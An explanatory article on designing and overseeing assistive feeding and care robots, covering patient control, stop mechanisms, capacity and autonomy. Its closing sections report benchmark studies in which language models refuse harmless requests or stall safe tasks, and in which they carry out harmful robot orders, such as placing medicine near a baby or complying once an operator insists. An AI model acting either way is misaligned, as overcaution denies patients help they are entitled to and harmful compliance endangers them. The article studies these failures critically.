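| Completion reports | A signal tells her that the arm has finished and will stay still until her next command |

A feeding robot's controls leave less room for error than an elevator's, because the fork may block the patient's view of the screen. Shneiderman mostly discusses visual displays but adds that sound and touch can help users with disabilities. Sound may work best near the face. Progress indicators also matter more, because an arm that is calculating its next move may suddenly start moving, yet it looks just like one that is waiting for a command.

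### A feeding robot designed with two of its users

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot developed with Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, two co-authors with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs). Schrenk died in 2023, months before a planned trial in his home, and his friend Ko continued the work.

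Schrenk helped the team list 15 things that could go wrong during a meal, from a coughing fit to a failed network. He pointed out that users could solve many of these problems themselves if they could repeat a movement, steer the arm or adapt it to the room. The team therefore let the user control the sequence through a web app on her own phone, tablet or laptop.

To choose a bite, the user taps a piece of food in a live picture of the plate. Software suggests three possible outlines of that piece, and she picks one or taps again. The arm spears the food and waits in a resting position. When she is ready, it moves in front of her, finds her face with its camera and brings the fork to her mouth in a straight line. It stays there until she sends it away.

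The team had shown Schrenk two alternatives. One put a button on every piece of food the software could find. These buttons were easier to press but could clutter the screen. The other had buttons labeled with food names. That suits people who don't want to pick each bite, but it gives them no way around the problem if the robot keeps misidentifying a food. Tapping the picture gives the most control, but it is slow with some assistive devices. In the later trials, a man who operated his phone by voice typically took 22 seconds to select a bite, while people who could touch the screen took about six.

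The user can pause the arm during any movement, then resume, go back or try again. The app also offers teleoperation, with buttons that shift or rotate the fork or turn a single joint. Schrenk designed the pause controls by describing what he wanted while a researcher changed a mock-up in front of him. He and the team also decided that the screen should show elapsed time while the arm plans, the percentage completed while it moves, and a lock symbol when it will not move until the user presses something.

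Users who want to press fewer buttons can let the robot continue automatically at three points: after it picks up food, before it approaches the face, and after the bite. After pickup, software estimates the probability that food is on the fork. If the estimate stays at 0.75 or higher for three seconds, the arm moves on, and if it stays at 0.25 or lower, the arm returns to the plate. If the estimate falls in between, the user decides.

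Automatic continuation can also undo a command. During the first trial meal, a man pressed "back" by mistake and the arm withdrew from his mouth. The software then found his face again and sent the fork straight back. The team fixed this before the next meal. Other designers can avoid the problem if every withdraw command turns off automatic continuation until the user asks for food again.

### Stopping the arm

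The pause button is for ordinary interruptions, and the user can resume by herself afterward. The robot also has a physical emergency stop button within the user's reach, but a researcher has to restart the software after someone presses it. Without a pause button, a patient eating alone would have to choose between putting up with a small problem and ending her meal.

People pressed the emergency stop three times during the campus trials. Ko pressed it when the arm made a very large, unnecessary movement, and the arm stopped immediately. At another meal, a researcher pressed it for the same reason and nothing happened, so a colleague shut down the control software. A third person pressed it by accident. The software was already checking that the button was connected, but this evidently did not guarantee that a press would register. The team later replaced the button's worn adapter. Three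 presses are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the failed press is a good reason to test the button before every meal.

A sensor in the fork assembly also stops the arm if it measures too much force. The limit is 1 newton (roughly the weight of 100 grams) when the fork approaches the face, about 50 newtons when it spears food and 4 newtons at other times. The robot needs different limits because piercing a carrot takes more than 1 newton, but a 50-newton push against the face could injure someone. Even the lowest limit stops the arm only after the fork has touched something, and a force that is harmless to a lip may injure an eye.

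The last safeguard is a watchdog, a program that checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm stops if it goes 0.5 seconds without receiving an all-clear from the watchdog. If it is moving at 10 cm per second, it can travel some distance in that time:

10 cm per second × 0.5 seconds = 5 cm

The assumed speed is realistic, since the team limited the fork to 10 cm per second near the mouth at the first meal and 12 cm per second afterward. At 12 cm per second, the fork could travel 6 cm before the watchdog triggered, plus a little more while braking. A fork 4 cm from a patient's face could therefore reach her before it stopped. The force limit might not protect her either, because the all-clear may have stopped due to a lost force sensor.

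Cutting the delay to 0.1 seconds would reduce the distance to 1 cm, but the arm would stop after about six missed messages instead of 30, so brief wireless dropouts would interrupt more meals. Slowing the arm to 2 cm per second for the last 5 cm would also limit the distance to 1 cm and add only two seconds to each approach. Slowing the arm seems the better option, especially since users can already adjust the speed near their mouth in the app.

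### Six meals on campus

Five participants and Ko each used the robot to eat a meal of their choice in an office, conference room or cafeteria. They all need help from caregivers to eat, though two can sometimes feed themselves. For these meals, the researchers did not offer teleoperation or most of the custom settings.

| User | Control method | Median time per bite | Successful attempts to pick up food | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions |
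|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Voice | 2 min 26 s | 15 of 19 | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | Stylus | 1 min 10 s | 24 of 37 | 2 | 10 |
| P3 | Stylus | 1 min | 31 of 45 | 7 | 7 |
| P4 | Touch | 1 min 10 s | 30 of 34 | 22 | 3 |
| P5 | Touch | 1 min 15 s | 23 of 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Ko | Mouth joystick | 1 min 41 s | 14 of 18 | 3 | 2 |

Overall, the robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%. The team was aiming for 80%, which it considered the lowest rate users would accept. The robot was more reliable at bringing the food to the mouth. The arm stopped where the user could eat the bite 94% of the time for P1 and every time for the others.

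Users solved 47 problems themselves, but researchers had to step in 24 times, an average of four times per meal. P1 solved eight of nine problems and P2 only two of 12. (The paper's text swaps these two results, but its table and event log both match the figures given here.) Several of P2's problems involved a force sensor that kept losing its connection. No button in the app could fix this, so a patient alone at home would have had to stop eating.

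P4 solved the most problems, but most of them were browser windows that opened over the app, including eight requests to sign in to Google. Two of those requests canceled a movement. Patients already know how to use their own phones, but pop-ups and calls can interrupt controls that run on them. The phone should block both during meals, and the emergency stop should never depend on the phone.

People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite, so the robot was slow for everyone. P1 waited longest partly because he could not give voice commands while chewing or while anyone was talking. The fork stayed at his mouth for about another 30 seconds after each bite. Ko could use his joystick while others talked, but he clicked it by sucking air through a straw, which is a choking hazard with food in the mouth. He also had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick. Both men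 had the most trouble giving commands when the fork was closest, so designers should check that each patient can stop the arm with a full mouth and the fork in front of them.

Ko and four of the five participants felt confident that they would stay safe. Their usability ratings ranged from an F to an A+. The F came from P3, who already had a custom 3D-printed tool for feeding himself and thought the robot would be more useful to people who could not feed themselves.

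### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days, three in his wheelchair and two in bed. This time he could steer the arm and change its settings, and he needed to do both. Under some lighting the robot had so much trouble detecting his face that he would not let it approach by itself, because he feared it would come near his eyes. Steering the fork to his mouth took many commands at first. He then changed the arm's resting position so that he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint, which took one button press.

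In six of the ten meals, the robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth without his steering it, and in five it picked up at least 80% by itself. Ko made up for many of the failures by taking over. Sometimes he let the arm position itself above the food, paused it and steered it the rest of the way himself. He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had just kept trying and failing.

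An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised Ko's independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision" on a US Medicare scale, meaning that a caregiver stays on standby and helps now and then. This is a real improvement for someone who otherwise depends on others for every bite, but the evidence comes from one man, who had helped develop the robot. Researchers set up the robot, cut his food and monitored the software, so the study does not show that he could manage with only a caregiver's help.

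Ko had set five goals and achieved three: eating while watching television, having dinner with a caregiver, and feeding himself while a caregiver did other work. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while working, because operating the robot took too much of his attention. His caregivers also expected to feed him by hand when he was in a hurry, since setting up the robot took time, and Ko thought that was reasonable. Researchers should include caregivers' setup time when they measure whether a robot saves work.

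### Patients who cannot speak, press quickly or keep watching

Two years earlier, Schrenk had led interviews for *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) with ten people who need help eating. Participants watched short videos of a robot feeding someone at a social meal, including versions in which it misunderstood the person, and discussed four ways to ask for a bite.

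| How the user asks | Advantage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a button | Discreet and simple, and even a tongue switch will do | Someone else presses it, or the user's hand is too weak that day |
| Opens her mouth | Works without speech or hand movement | The robot mistakes a yawn or talking for a request |
| Speaks | Works without hand movement | Noise or a speech impairment hides the command, or someone else says it |
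| Stops talking | Needs no deliberate signal | The robot takes a pause for thought as the end of a sentence |

The button was the most popular option, and most participants disliked the automatic one because they felt they would lose control. Some wanted a second method as a backup, including a woman who would use voice commands on days when she could not press a button. Participants came mainly from Schrenk's contacts, and because they were judging videos, actual use might change their minds. But his involvement probably made the answers more candid, since he and the participants could compare experiences that the other researchers had not had.

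People who cannot speak may need several ways to communicate with a robot at once. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025), a review of 42 papers, mentions a person with quadriplegia who could not speak and used a robot through a layered communication system. The review notes that a robot that waits for the user's agreement needs more communication than one that acts unless the user objects. But waiting is safer for someone who responds slowly. If a patient needs ten seconds to press a button, she cannot object within five. A robot should wait for a patient's agreement before doing anything that involves touching her.

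Designers can also make a robot easier to stop. The drinking robots that approach only while the user faces them stop when the user turns away. This suits a patient who can hold a position but cannot press a button quickly. It would work less well for someone with involuntary head movements, because the robot would keep stopping.

Patients who cannot always pay attention need a robot that does something sensible when they forget about it. During the campus meals, one woman left the fork at her mouth for about a minute because she had forgotten she needed to press a button. P1 once talked for about two minutes with the arm in front of his face. After an agreed time, the arm could back away and wait beside the plate, which would also let the user clearly see the people she is talking to.

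A robot can require even less of the user's attention if it infers commands from natural signals, as the two feeding systems that Gupta and colleagues analyzed do. Users commented mostly favorably on those systems, which seems to conflict with the interviews, where most people disliked automatic feeding. One explanation is that the people interviewed had seen a robot that reacted only to silence, while one of the later systems could also detect chewing. Another is that nearly everyone who tried the later systems could have pushed the arm away, so they had less to fear from a mistake.

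### Feeling in control while deciding very little

Gupta and colleagues argue that a robot that responds to natural signals may let users "feel in control, even if they don't actually have any explicit control input." This is reasonable if the sensors work, because a person who delays the next bite by chewing is influencing the robot. But this doesn't show that feeling in control is enough, and a hospital study shows how much that feeling can differ from actual control.

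In *Relational autonomy with robots*, Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) observed nine patients with severely limited movement in a Barcelona hospital that provides palliative care. A modified commercial feeding arm gave each patient a snack on five days, for 45 feedings in all. Three patients asked for each spoonful with a button, three asked with their gaze and mouth, and the robot also spoke to the other three. The three versions made no noticeable difference to how the feeding went, and no patient coughed, vomited or inhaled food.

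Patients spoke very positively about their autonomy, but they could decide very little. They had to eat a dairy dessert that the robot could handle, which at first meant skimmed yogurt. One man who asked for custard was given yogurt. Patients also had no say in how many people watched them or how long they had to wait while an engineer adjusted the arm, which usually took about 20 minutes but sometimes took 45.

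Vallès-Peris and colleagues suggest that the patients valued the attention that came with the robot. Relatives visited or called to see it, and when asked whether she wanted to continue, an 86-year-old woman said yes, "with many people." The researchers discuss the Hawthorne effect, in which people respond to being part of a study, but don't dismiss the patients' answers as a mistake. In their view, autonomy depends on a person's relationships and the help available to her, so a robot that strengthens these can support her autonomy.

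That is a good reason to care about the patients' experience, and for someone near the end of life, company may matter more than a choice of dessert. But their answers are not evidence that they controlled the robot. A hospital that relied on those answers could conclude that the controls were fine when patients actually liked the visitors. The hospital should also record how often patients tried to choose, delay or stop something, and how often they succeeded.

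Gupta and colleagues suggest that people who would otherwise depend on a caregiver may still feel in control of a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If so, patients' feelings are an unreliable guide to safety, and those who most need protection may be the least likely to complain.

Inferred signals are safest when they are used to hold the arm back. If the robot wrongly infers that a patient is still chewing, she waits a little longer, but if it wrongly infers that she has finished, it may push food toward a full mouth. Requiring a deliberate signal for every bite would prevent the second mistake but remove much of the convenience. A patient could reasonably choose to let the arm approach on inferred signals once she has shown that she can stop it with a deliberate one.

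### When the network or power fails

The feeding robot that Nanavati and colleagues built stops when its force sensor loses its Wi-Fi connection, which happened several times during the campus meals. A patient who cannot move her head may be stuck if the fork is between her teeth when the arm stops. The arm needs to be able to withdraw without the network, and it should move slowly because it may no longer be able to measure force.

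A mechanical safeguard can work without any connection. On the Barcelona robot, a magnet holds the spoon in place and lets it come off in a collision. Software also stops the robot when the turning force in its joints gets too high, but the magnet would still release the spoon if that software crashed.

Power failures need a separate plan. Nanavati and colleagues' robot can run on a wheelchair battery, a portable power station or a wall outlet, but they do not report what the arm does if the power fails. Some robot arms have brakes that lock the joints, which could trap a patient against her headrest. Others sink under their own weight and could land on her. Shneiderman notes that elevators have several backup systems to keep them from falling when the power fails or a cable breaks. A care robot needs similar backups, and testers should cut its power at different points in the arm's path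 with a dummy in the patient's place.

The patient's way of calling for help should have its own power supply and connection. If the robot, phone and alarm all use the same home router, one fault could stop the robot with a fork at the patient's mouth and leave her unable to call for help.

### Seeing and shutting out a remote operator

When someone can control a robot remotely, the patient also needs to know who is connected and be able to disconnect them. The feeding studies had researchers in the room, so they did not test such controls, but Shneiderman's principles suggest what to build.

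Before an operator connects, the robot should tell the patient who the operator is, what the task is, and whether the operator will be able to see and hear her. The operator should be able to connect only if she agrees. During the session, a light on the robot should show that the camera is on. Wiring the light to the camera's power supply would prevent a software fault from turning off the light while the camera is running. A patient with poor eyesight also needs a spoken announcement and an occasional sound. After the session, the patient should get a short record of who connected, for how long, and what they recorded.

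The patient also needs two ways to interrupt. "Stop" halts the movement but lets the operator stay and help. "Leave" cuts off the operator's video, sound and controls. If she uses "Leave" while the robot is holding a hot drink, the robot must be able to put the drink down or back away without the operator. A robot that cannot do that should not hold hot drinks under remote control.

A lens cover is the simplest protection, but it does not block the microphone, and a patient who cannot use her hands cannot put it on. She needs a command that switches off both the camera and the microphone, and a visible sign that they are off. The review of robots for older adults reports concerns that constant monitoring discourages people from speaking freely or sharing personal information. Letting patients turn monitoring off may therefore make them more willing to keep the robot in the room.

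The patient should hold these powers even if a relative bought the robot and manages the account. The same display and record should cover relatives, company employees and any clinician who takes over remotely. She may also want to agree to exceptions in advance. For example, her sister could connect without asking if the robot detects a fall, but nobody could do so while the patient is in the bathroom.

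## Dangerous orders, refusals and patients who cannot decide

A care robot should not follow every order, even when its controls let a patient say clearly what she wants. Some orders could hurt people, and some patients cannot weigh the decision they face. But a robot that always took the safest course would end up controlling the patient's life. What the robot should do depends mainly on who bears the risk and whether the patient can make that particular decision.

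| Situation | Example | What the robot should do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient declines help | A woman does not want lunch | Accept the answer, and ask again only as she has agreed | The patient |
| The patient accepts a personal risk | A man with diabetes asks for a second slice of cake | State the risk once, offer a safer choice, then do as he asks within any hard limit | The patient, within hard limits that a clinician sets beforehand |
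| The order endangers someone else | A grandmother wants her tablets left on a low table while a toddler visits | Decline the dangerous part, explain why and suggest another way | The household's safety rules, since she cannot accept the risk for the child |
| The patient lacks capacity for this decision | A man with dementia refuses a heart tablet because he wrongly believes he has taken it | Use no force, keep him safe and escalate | An authorized proxy or a clinician, guided by his wishes |

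When a patient declines help, the robot only has to leave her alone. It should not keep asking whether she wants lunch until she gives in. She should also know who will be told about her refusals. One skipped lunch is a private matter, but a week of them may mean that she is ill.

Accepting a risk is harder because the robot may have to take part. If a robot refuses to fetch cake, a man who can walk to the kitchen can still get it himself, but for a man who cannot leave his bed the refusal is in effect a ban. The same refusal therefore restricts the most disabled patients most, which is a good reason to keep hard limits few and reserve them for severe harm, such as an overdose or choking. A hard limit also restricts only what the robot will do. A patient who objects to the limit should raise it with the clinician who set it, and they may agree to change it.

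### Autonomy, restraint and paternalism

In 2014 the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argued for deferring to frail older people who have capacity and live at home. A care robot can serve several aims, including safety, privacy and independence, and they give autonomy priority when these conflict. Younger adults may skip their exercises, eat badly and climb on chairs without anyone overruling them, and people do not lose that freedom by becoming old or frail.

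One good reply is that a patient's choice today can limit his choices later. A man who refuses every walk may lose the strength to walk at all, and his daughter may have to drive over at night when he falls. These are reasons for the robot to encourage him to walk and for his daughter to tell him what she is willing to do, but they don't justify letting the robot overrule him, since a capable man of forty is allowed to make the same bad choice.

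Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who study robotics and its ethics, warned in 2012 that a robot might gain too much power over the person in its care. Few people would object if it turned off a forgotten burner, but the same reasoning could allow it to keep someone away from the stove, and later to block the front door, with safety as the excuse. The Sharkeys listed loss of control and loss of personal liberty among the main risks of robot care.

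If nothing in the house can turn off the burner, the family may move the person into a locked ward, so letting a robot do it can preserve more freedom than it takes away. That argument does not justify letting the robot block a door. A sensible rule is that a robot may make objects safe in ways the patient knows about, but may never hold her, bar her way or lock her in. If a confused man heads for a busy road, the robot can call out to him and summon help, but a person has to decide whether to stop him physically.

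Yang and colleagues borrow the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for a robot that acts for the user's supposed benefit when the user may not know its aim or agree with it. For example, a robot might serve a woman smaller portions because her son has changed a setting. Keeping the change secret makes this worse because she can't object to it. Yang and colleagues also cite research linking a greater sense of control to better health in older adults. Healthier people may just have more control, but if a sense of control does improve health, taking control away for the sake of health partly defeats the purpose.

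Sometimes a robot that seems paternalistic is following the patient's own earlier instructions. For example, a man who is trying to stop drinking may tell the robot to refuse if he later asks for whisky. This arrangement is fair if he understood it when he made it and can cancel it, perhaps after a day's delay so that he can't cancel it just to satisfy a craving.

### When the risk falls on someone else

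A patient's consent covers only risks to herself. Even her right to refuse treatment that would clearly help her does not apply if the refusal may harm another person, according to ATrain Education's *Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, a US training course.

A robot should refuse an order when it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to someone other than the patient. If it refused every order that carried some risk to others, it could not carry hot tea past a visitor. Other adults can also accept a risk, as when a husband agrees to steady his wife while the robot lifts her. A visiting toddler is too young to do so, so the robot should not leave a grandmother's tablets within the child's reach, however often she repeats the order. It can put them in a high cupboard and bring her one when it is due. Once the child goes home, the robot no longer has this reason to refuse.

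### Capacity for one decision at a time

A patient has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be able to choose soup over a sandwich but unable to weigh the danger of stopping a blood thinner. An infection, poor sleep or a new drug can also leave him confused in the evening and clear-headed by breakfast. A robot with a single "dementia mode" that a relative switches on after the diagnosis would not adjust to the decision or to these changes. Brian Marquis can turn down a workout without anyone testing his reasoning, but refusing a medicine may call for a closer look.

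A patient can make an unwise choice and still be capable of deciding. If refusing treatment counted as evidence of incapacity, she would have the right to decide only for as long as she agreed. A better test is whether she can explain what the medicine is for, what may happen without it and why she does not want it. A woman who knows that a tablet prevents strokes, but would rather risk one than feel dizzy all day, has made a decision. If she instead refuses the tablet because she says she took it this morning, and the packet is still full, she is mistaken, and showing her the packet may be enough to correct the mistake.

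The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the standard for capacity should rise with the stakes. Critics object that a patient could then count as able to accept an operation but unable to refuse it, although she understands the same facts either way. One way to avoid this is to keep the standard the same and check more carefully whether the patient meets it when a mistake would be grave. A robot can follow that rule by accepting a refusal of pudding but telling a person if someone with known spells of confusion refuses a heart tablet.

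The robot should not assess capacity itself, because slow or repetitive speech may come from a stroke, deafness, a second language or tiredness. But it can make deciding easier by using short sentences or pictures, allowing more time and asking again at a better hour. If a dose can safely wait until morning, the patient may be able to decide for herself by then. If it cannot wait, the robot should tell a named person what it offered, how she replied and how long there is to act. Meanwhile, it must not push the tablet toward her mouth or hide it in her food, since hiding it would take the decision away from her without her knowing.

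### Advance instructions and family proxies

A patient who expects to lose capacity can make some decisions in advance. Her instructions to a robot have to be more specific than a general wish to stay safe. Each should state what triggers it, what the robot does, whom the robot calls and how the patient can cancel the instruction. For example, she might write that if she refuses her heart tablet twice, the robot should call her sister, then the nurse if her sister does not answer within half an hour. She might also forbid any use of the bedroom camera.

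A patient's later wishes may contradict an instruction she gave while competent. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian asked for meatless meals and now, with advanced dementia, reaches happily for a ham sandwich. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that the values a person formed while competent should govern her later care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient living now has interests of her own, which an old document may overlook. This case is hard, especially if her diet was a matter of faith, and somebody who knew her should decide. Physical contact is easier to settle, because the robot's arm must stop if she pulls away, even if she once asked in writing for it to continue.

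Some people would like a machine that knows them well to speak for them. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards of imagined household agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine people with memory problems, each accompanied by a family caregiver. People with memory problems suggested an agent that knew them well might argue for their needs once they no longer could. Healthy participants wanted such an agent to be ready if their cognition declined, but resisted having one beforehand because they feared it would make dementia more likely.

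Nobody in that study lived with an agent, so the answers express hopes and fears. A robot could usefully report that a woman has chosen tea over coffee for three years, but this doesn't show how she would weigh an operation. The company behind the agent may also have different interests from hers. People can get much of the benefit without years of monitoring by recording their wishes with a relative or clinician while they are well.

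If the patient cannot decide and has left no instruction, a proxy has to decide for her. The proxy's authority should come from the patient or a legal process, and it should specify which decisions it covers. Paying for the robot or holding its password does not make a relative a proxy, and managing his mother's money does not entitle a son to decide who sees her in the bath. As with pain pumps, the proxy needs permission and must also check the patient's condition before acting. The proxy should try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and go by her interests only if there is no way to tell. The robot should still ask the patient, because a person who cannot weigh a treatment may well be able to say that she is frightened.

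Monitoring is a common source of family conflict. *Ethics and technology*, a guide from the Australian aged-care research body ARIIA, reports that round-the-clock surveillance makes some older people feel restricted, while others welcome it because they can go out safely. Family members fear that older people will be pressured into using technology they don't want, though relatives sometimes apply that pressure themselves. If a father with capacity wants the camera off and his daughter wants it on, it stays off. She may tell him that worry keeps her awake, and he ought to take that seriously, but she may not secretly change the setting.

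If the father lacks the capacity to make this decision and two proxies disagree, the robot should refer the dispute to the clinician and keep to the last arrangement both proxies accepted, unless that arrangement has become dangerous. It should also tell the father, in words he can understand, whom it reports to.

### Weighing harm, benefit and autonomy by arithmetic

Anderson and Anderson (2008), a computer scientist and a philosopher, have tried to automate part of this weighing. Their paper *ETHEL* presents a system for elder care that decides when to remind a patient to take a medicine, when to accept a refusal and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot. Design and Implementation*, explains that the system rests on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, promote her welfare and protect her from harm.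 Each duty counts in favor of an action, but the others can outweigh it.

The Andersons score how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from +2 to −2. To find out how the duties trade off, they applied machine learning to cases on which ethicists have clear intuitions, a method they describe in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. An earlier program of theirs dealt with patients who refuse a recommended treatment. Four of the 18 possible cases were enough to produce a rule that covered the rest. Under that rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and would lead to some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

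For the reminder system, the overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how many hours that harm takes to develop. The overseer also enters the medicine's greatest benefit and how soon the patient would lose it. The scores change as the hours pass. If the patient could not do without the medicine, the robot might insist or report her refusal to the overseer, according to the trade news site AZoRobotics.

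Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a patient who is sometimes confused ignores a reminder to take her heart tablet. The doctor has rated the greatest harm from missing it as 2 and expects that harm after four hours, so the danger grows by 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 points an hour. After t hours, notifying the doctor scores +0.5t for preventing harm, and staying silent scores −0.5t.

gap in favor of notifying = 0.5t − (−0.5t) = t

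Suppose a gap of 1 counts as some harm, and a gap of 3 as a severe loss of benefit.

| Missed medicine | Doctor's entry | Gap after t hours | Gap needed | When the robot notifies the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet | Harm of 2 after 4 hours | t | 1 | After 1 hour |
| Painkiller | Benefit of 2, lost after 4 hours | t | 3 | After 3 hours |
| Vitamin | Benefit of 1, lost after 12 hours | t ÷ 6, up to 2 | 3 | Never |

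The autonomy score can override all of this. Suppose notifying the doctor scores −1 for autonomy, while staying silent scores +1 if the patient is confused and +2 if she has made a fully considered refusal. Silence then scores 2 points higher than notifying for the confused patient and 3 points higher for the other. If the rule tolerates a gap of 2 but not 3, the robot never reports a considered refusal, even of the heart tablet. The one-point difference between the patients therefore decides whether the doctor is told, and it depends on a judgment of capacity that cannot be derived from the scores.

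The main advantage of this method is that anyone can check it. If the doctor changes the heart tablet's time from four hours to eight, the notification moves from one hour to two, and a nurse or relative can see why.

Misselhorn doubts that ethicists should supply the answers, since reasonable people disagree about values and the patient has to live with the result. She also thinks three duties are too few, because they do not separate physical health from mental well-being and they leave out dignity and privacy. The rule also treats everyone alike, although one person may welcome being checked on when she has not moved for a while and another may find it maddening. Misselhorn proposes a robot that asks each user to choose between options in a series of scenarios, builds a profile of how the user ranks values such as autonomy and health, and keeps adjusting that profile.

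The Andersons could reply that a patient's own ranking may be distorted. An old man who feels useless may rate his health too low. Misselhorn expects this problem and would discuss such preferences with older people in interviews and focus groups before anyone builds the system. A more serious problem is that her robot keeps learning. If a patient gradually becomes confused, the robot will keep adapting to choices she can no longer weigh, and her profile will drift from the values she held. Once anyone doubts her capacity, the robot should stop updating the profile until a person has reviewed it.

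### Language models and harmful orders

The Andersons' system can choose only among actions its designers listed. A robot run by a language model takes orders in everyday speech, so the model has to recognize harmful ones.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot as acceptable or unacceptable. The only one of 31 harmful tasks that all four rated acceptable was removing people's mobility aids without their permission. Taking away a wheelchair can strand its owner, but moving it into a corner is ordinary tidying if she asked for it, so the harm depends on whether she gave permission. The chatbots are old, each gave only one such rating per task, and none controlled a robot. The test is worth repeating with current models because a care robot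 could get this order from a relative, a cleaner or the wheelchair's owner.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) reports a much larger test in a simulated patient room. Nakao and Takemoto used a language model to write 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, such as ignoring an alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. They gave these instructions to 72 models, along with a description of a room containing three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model could refuse or plan a sequence of actions using 11 robot skills. Another model then judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

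The models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases on average, with individual rates ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This gap matters to hospitals and families that want to keep patient data on their own computers, because they are the most likely to choose an open-weight model. The overall average is a poor estimate for a robot bought today, because it covers models released between January 2024 and April 2026, and the newer and larger ones generally did better.

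Models refused orders involving theft or open destruction more reliably than orders to delay an emergency response or adjust a medical device. One order was to raise the oxygen supply from a life-support machine. A nurse who has just examined the patient might have good reason to ask for that, but a visitor who is guessing could endanger the patient. The robot cannot judge this order by its wording alone, so it also needs to know who is speaking and what that person may authorize.

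Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each instruction as a harmless one, to catch models that seemed safe only because they refused everything. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless requests, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Across all models, those that refused more harmful orders did not tend to refuse more harmless ones. Within the Claude family, however, the models with fewer violations refused more harmless requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them. Refusing a third of requests would itself harm a patient who cannot fetch her own water.

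Fourteen models with extra medical training were no safer overall than the general models they came from. A prompt telling the 17 worst models to act responsibly reduced their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and it also made one small medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless requests.

The test covered written plans that no physical robot carried out. Nakao and Takemoto checked only 45 of the automatic judgments by hand. They also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have made some models look worse than they are in normal use.

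### Refusing in words and in action

More recent experiments with current models controlling robot arms suggest that written answers can make a model look too safe. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of ordinary text requests but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of them also directed the gripper of a physical robot, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. In 174 runs where models complied with the burner task, none mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, though the same models cite these dangers in text. The percentages are rough because there were only five tasks, each with one wording, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

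*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in control of a simulated arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. When the models were only asked about the risk, ten recognized it in more than 87% of cases. When they controlled the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused more than 70% of the time. The most relevant result for home care comes from the poisoning scenes, where the order was to put medicine or a cleaning product near food or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The models did worst in these scenes, refusing in 6.7% of them and completing the dangerous placement in 61.1%. In one case, Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while taking care not to bump the baby. Current models therefore tend to carry out orders like the grandmother's to leave her tablets on the low table.

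Only some models act less safely when controlling a robot than in chat. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene made a harmless-sounding order dangerous. The overall rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in a robot simulator, but three open-weight models accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rose from 2% to 80%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% throughout.

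The drawback for the OpenAI models was excessive caution. While controlling the robot, they declined or stopped to ask in 84% of cases where the job could be done safely. They also left 20% to 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, though mostly in the laboratory scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way to do the job more often than any other model. When no safe way existed, it followed the original order in only two of 220 episodes of robot control, but it complied in 54 more after the operator insisted.

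Whether a robot is wrong to give way depends on who is insisting and who would get hurt. A patient who has heard the risk and still wants her cake should get it, and Alt acknowledges that the tasks leave out people who are entitled to accept a risk to themselves. A model that refused whenever it detected danger could do well on all these tests but would be a bad companion for a capable adult. Researchers still need to test whether models can distinguish a risk to the patient from a risk to her grandchild, and a considered refusal from a confused one.

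Alt argues that robots need rules about who may overrule a refusal and what that person must say first, such as naming the danger. In a home, the patient could override a warning about her own diet by showing that she has understood it, but nobody could override the rule about tablets and toddlers by insisting. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the final safeguards should sit outside the model, where its mistakes cannot switch them off. A medicine dispenser, for example, could have a lock that enforces the daily maximum even if the model has approved one more tablet.

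## Where clinicians should oversee the robot

A lock can keep a dispenser from handing out too many tablets, but if a patient stops taking them, somebody has to ask her why, and a clinician may have to change the prescription. Clinicians can step in at four points: before anyone uses the robot, when it sends an alert, while it is working, and afterward, when they review its records.

| Point of oversight | Decisions that suit it | Response time | What the clinician must see | How it fails |
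|---|---|---|---|---|
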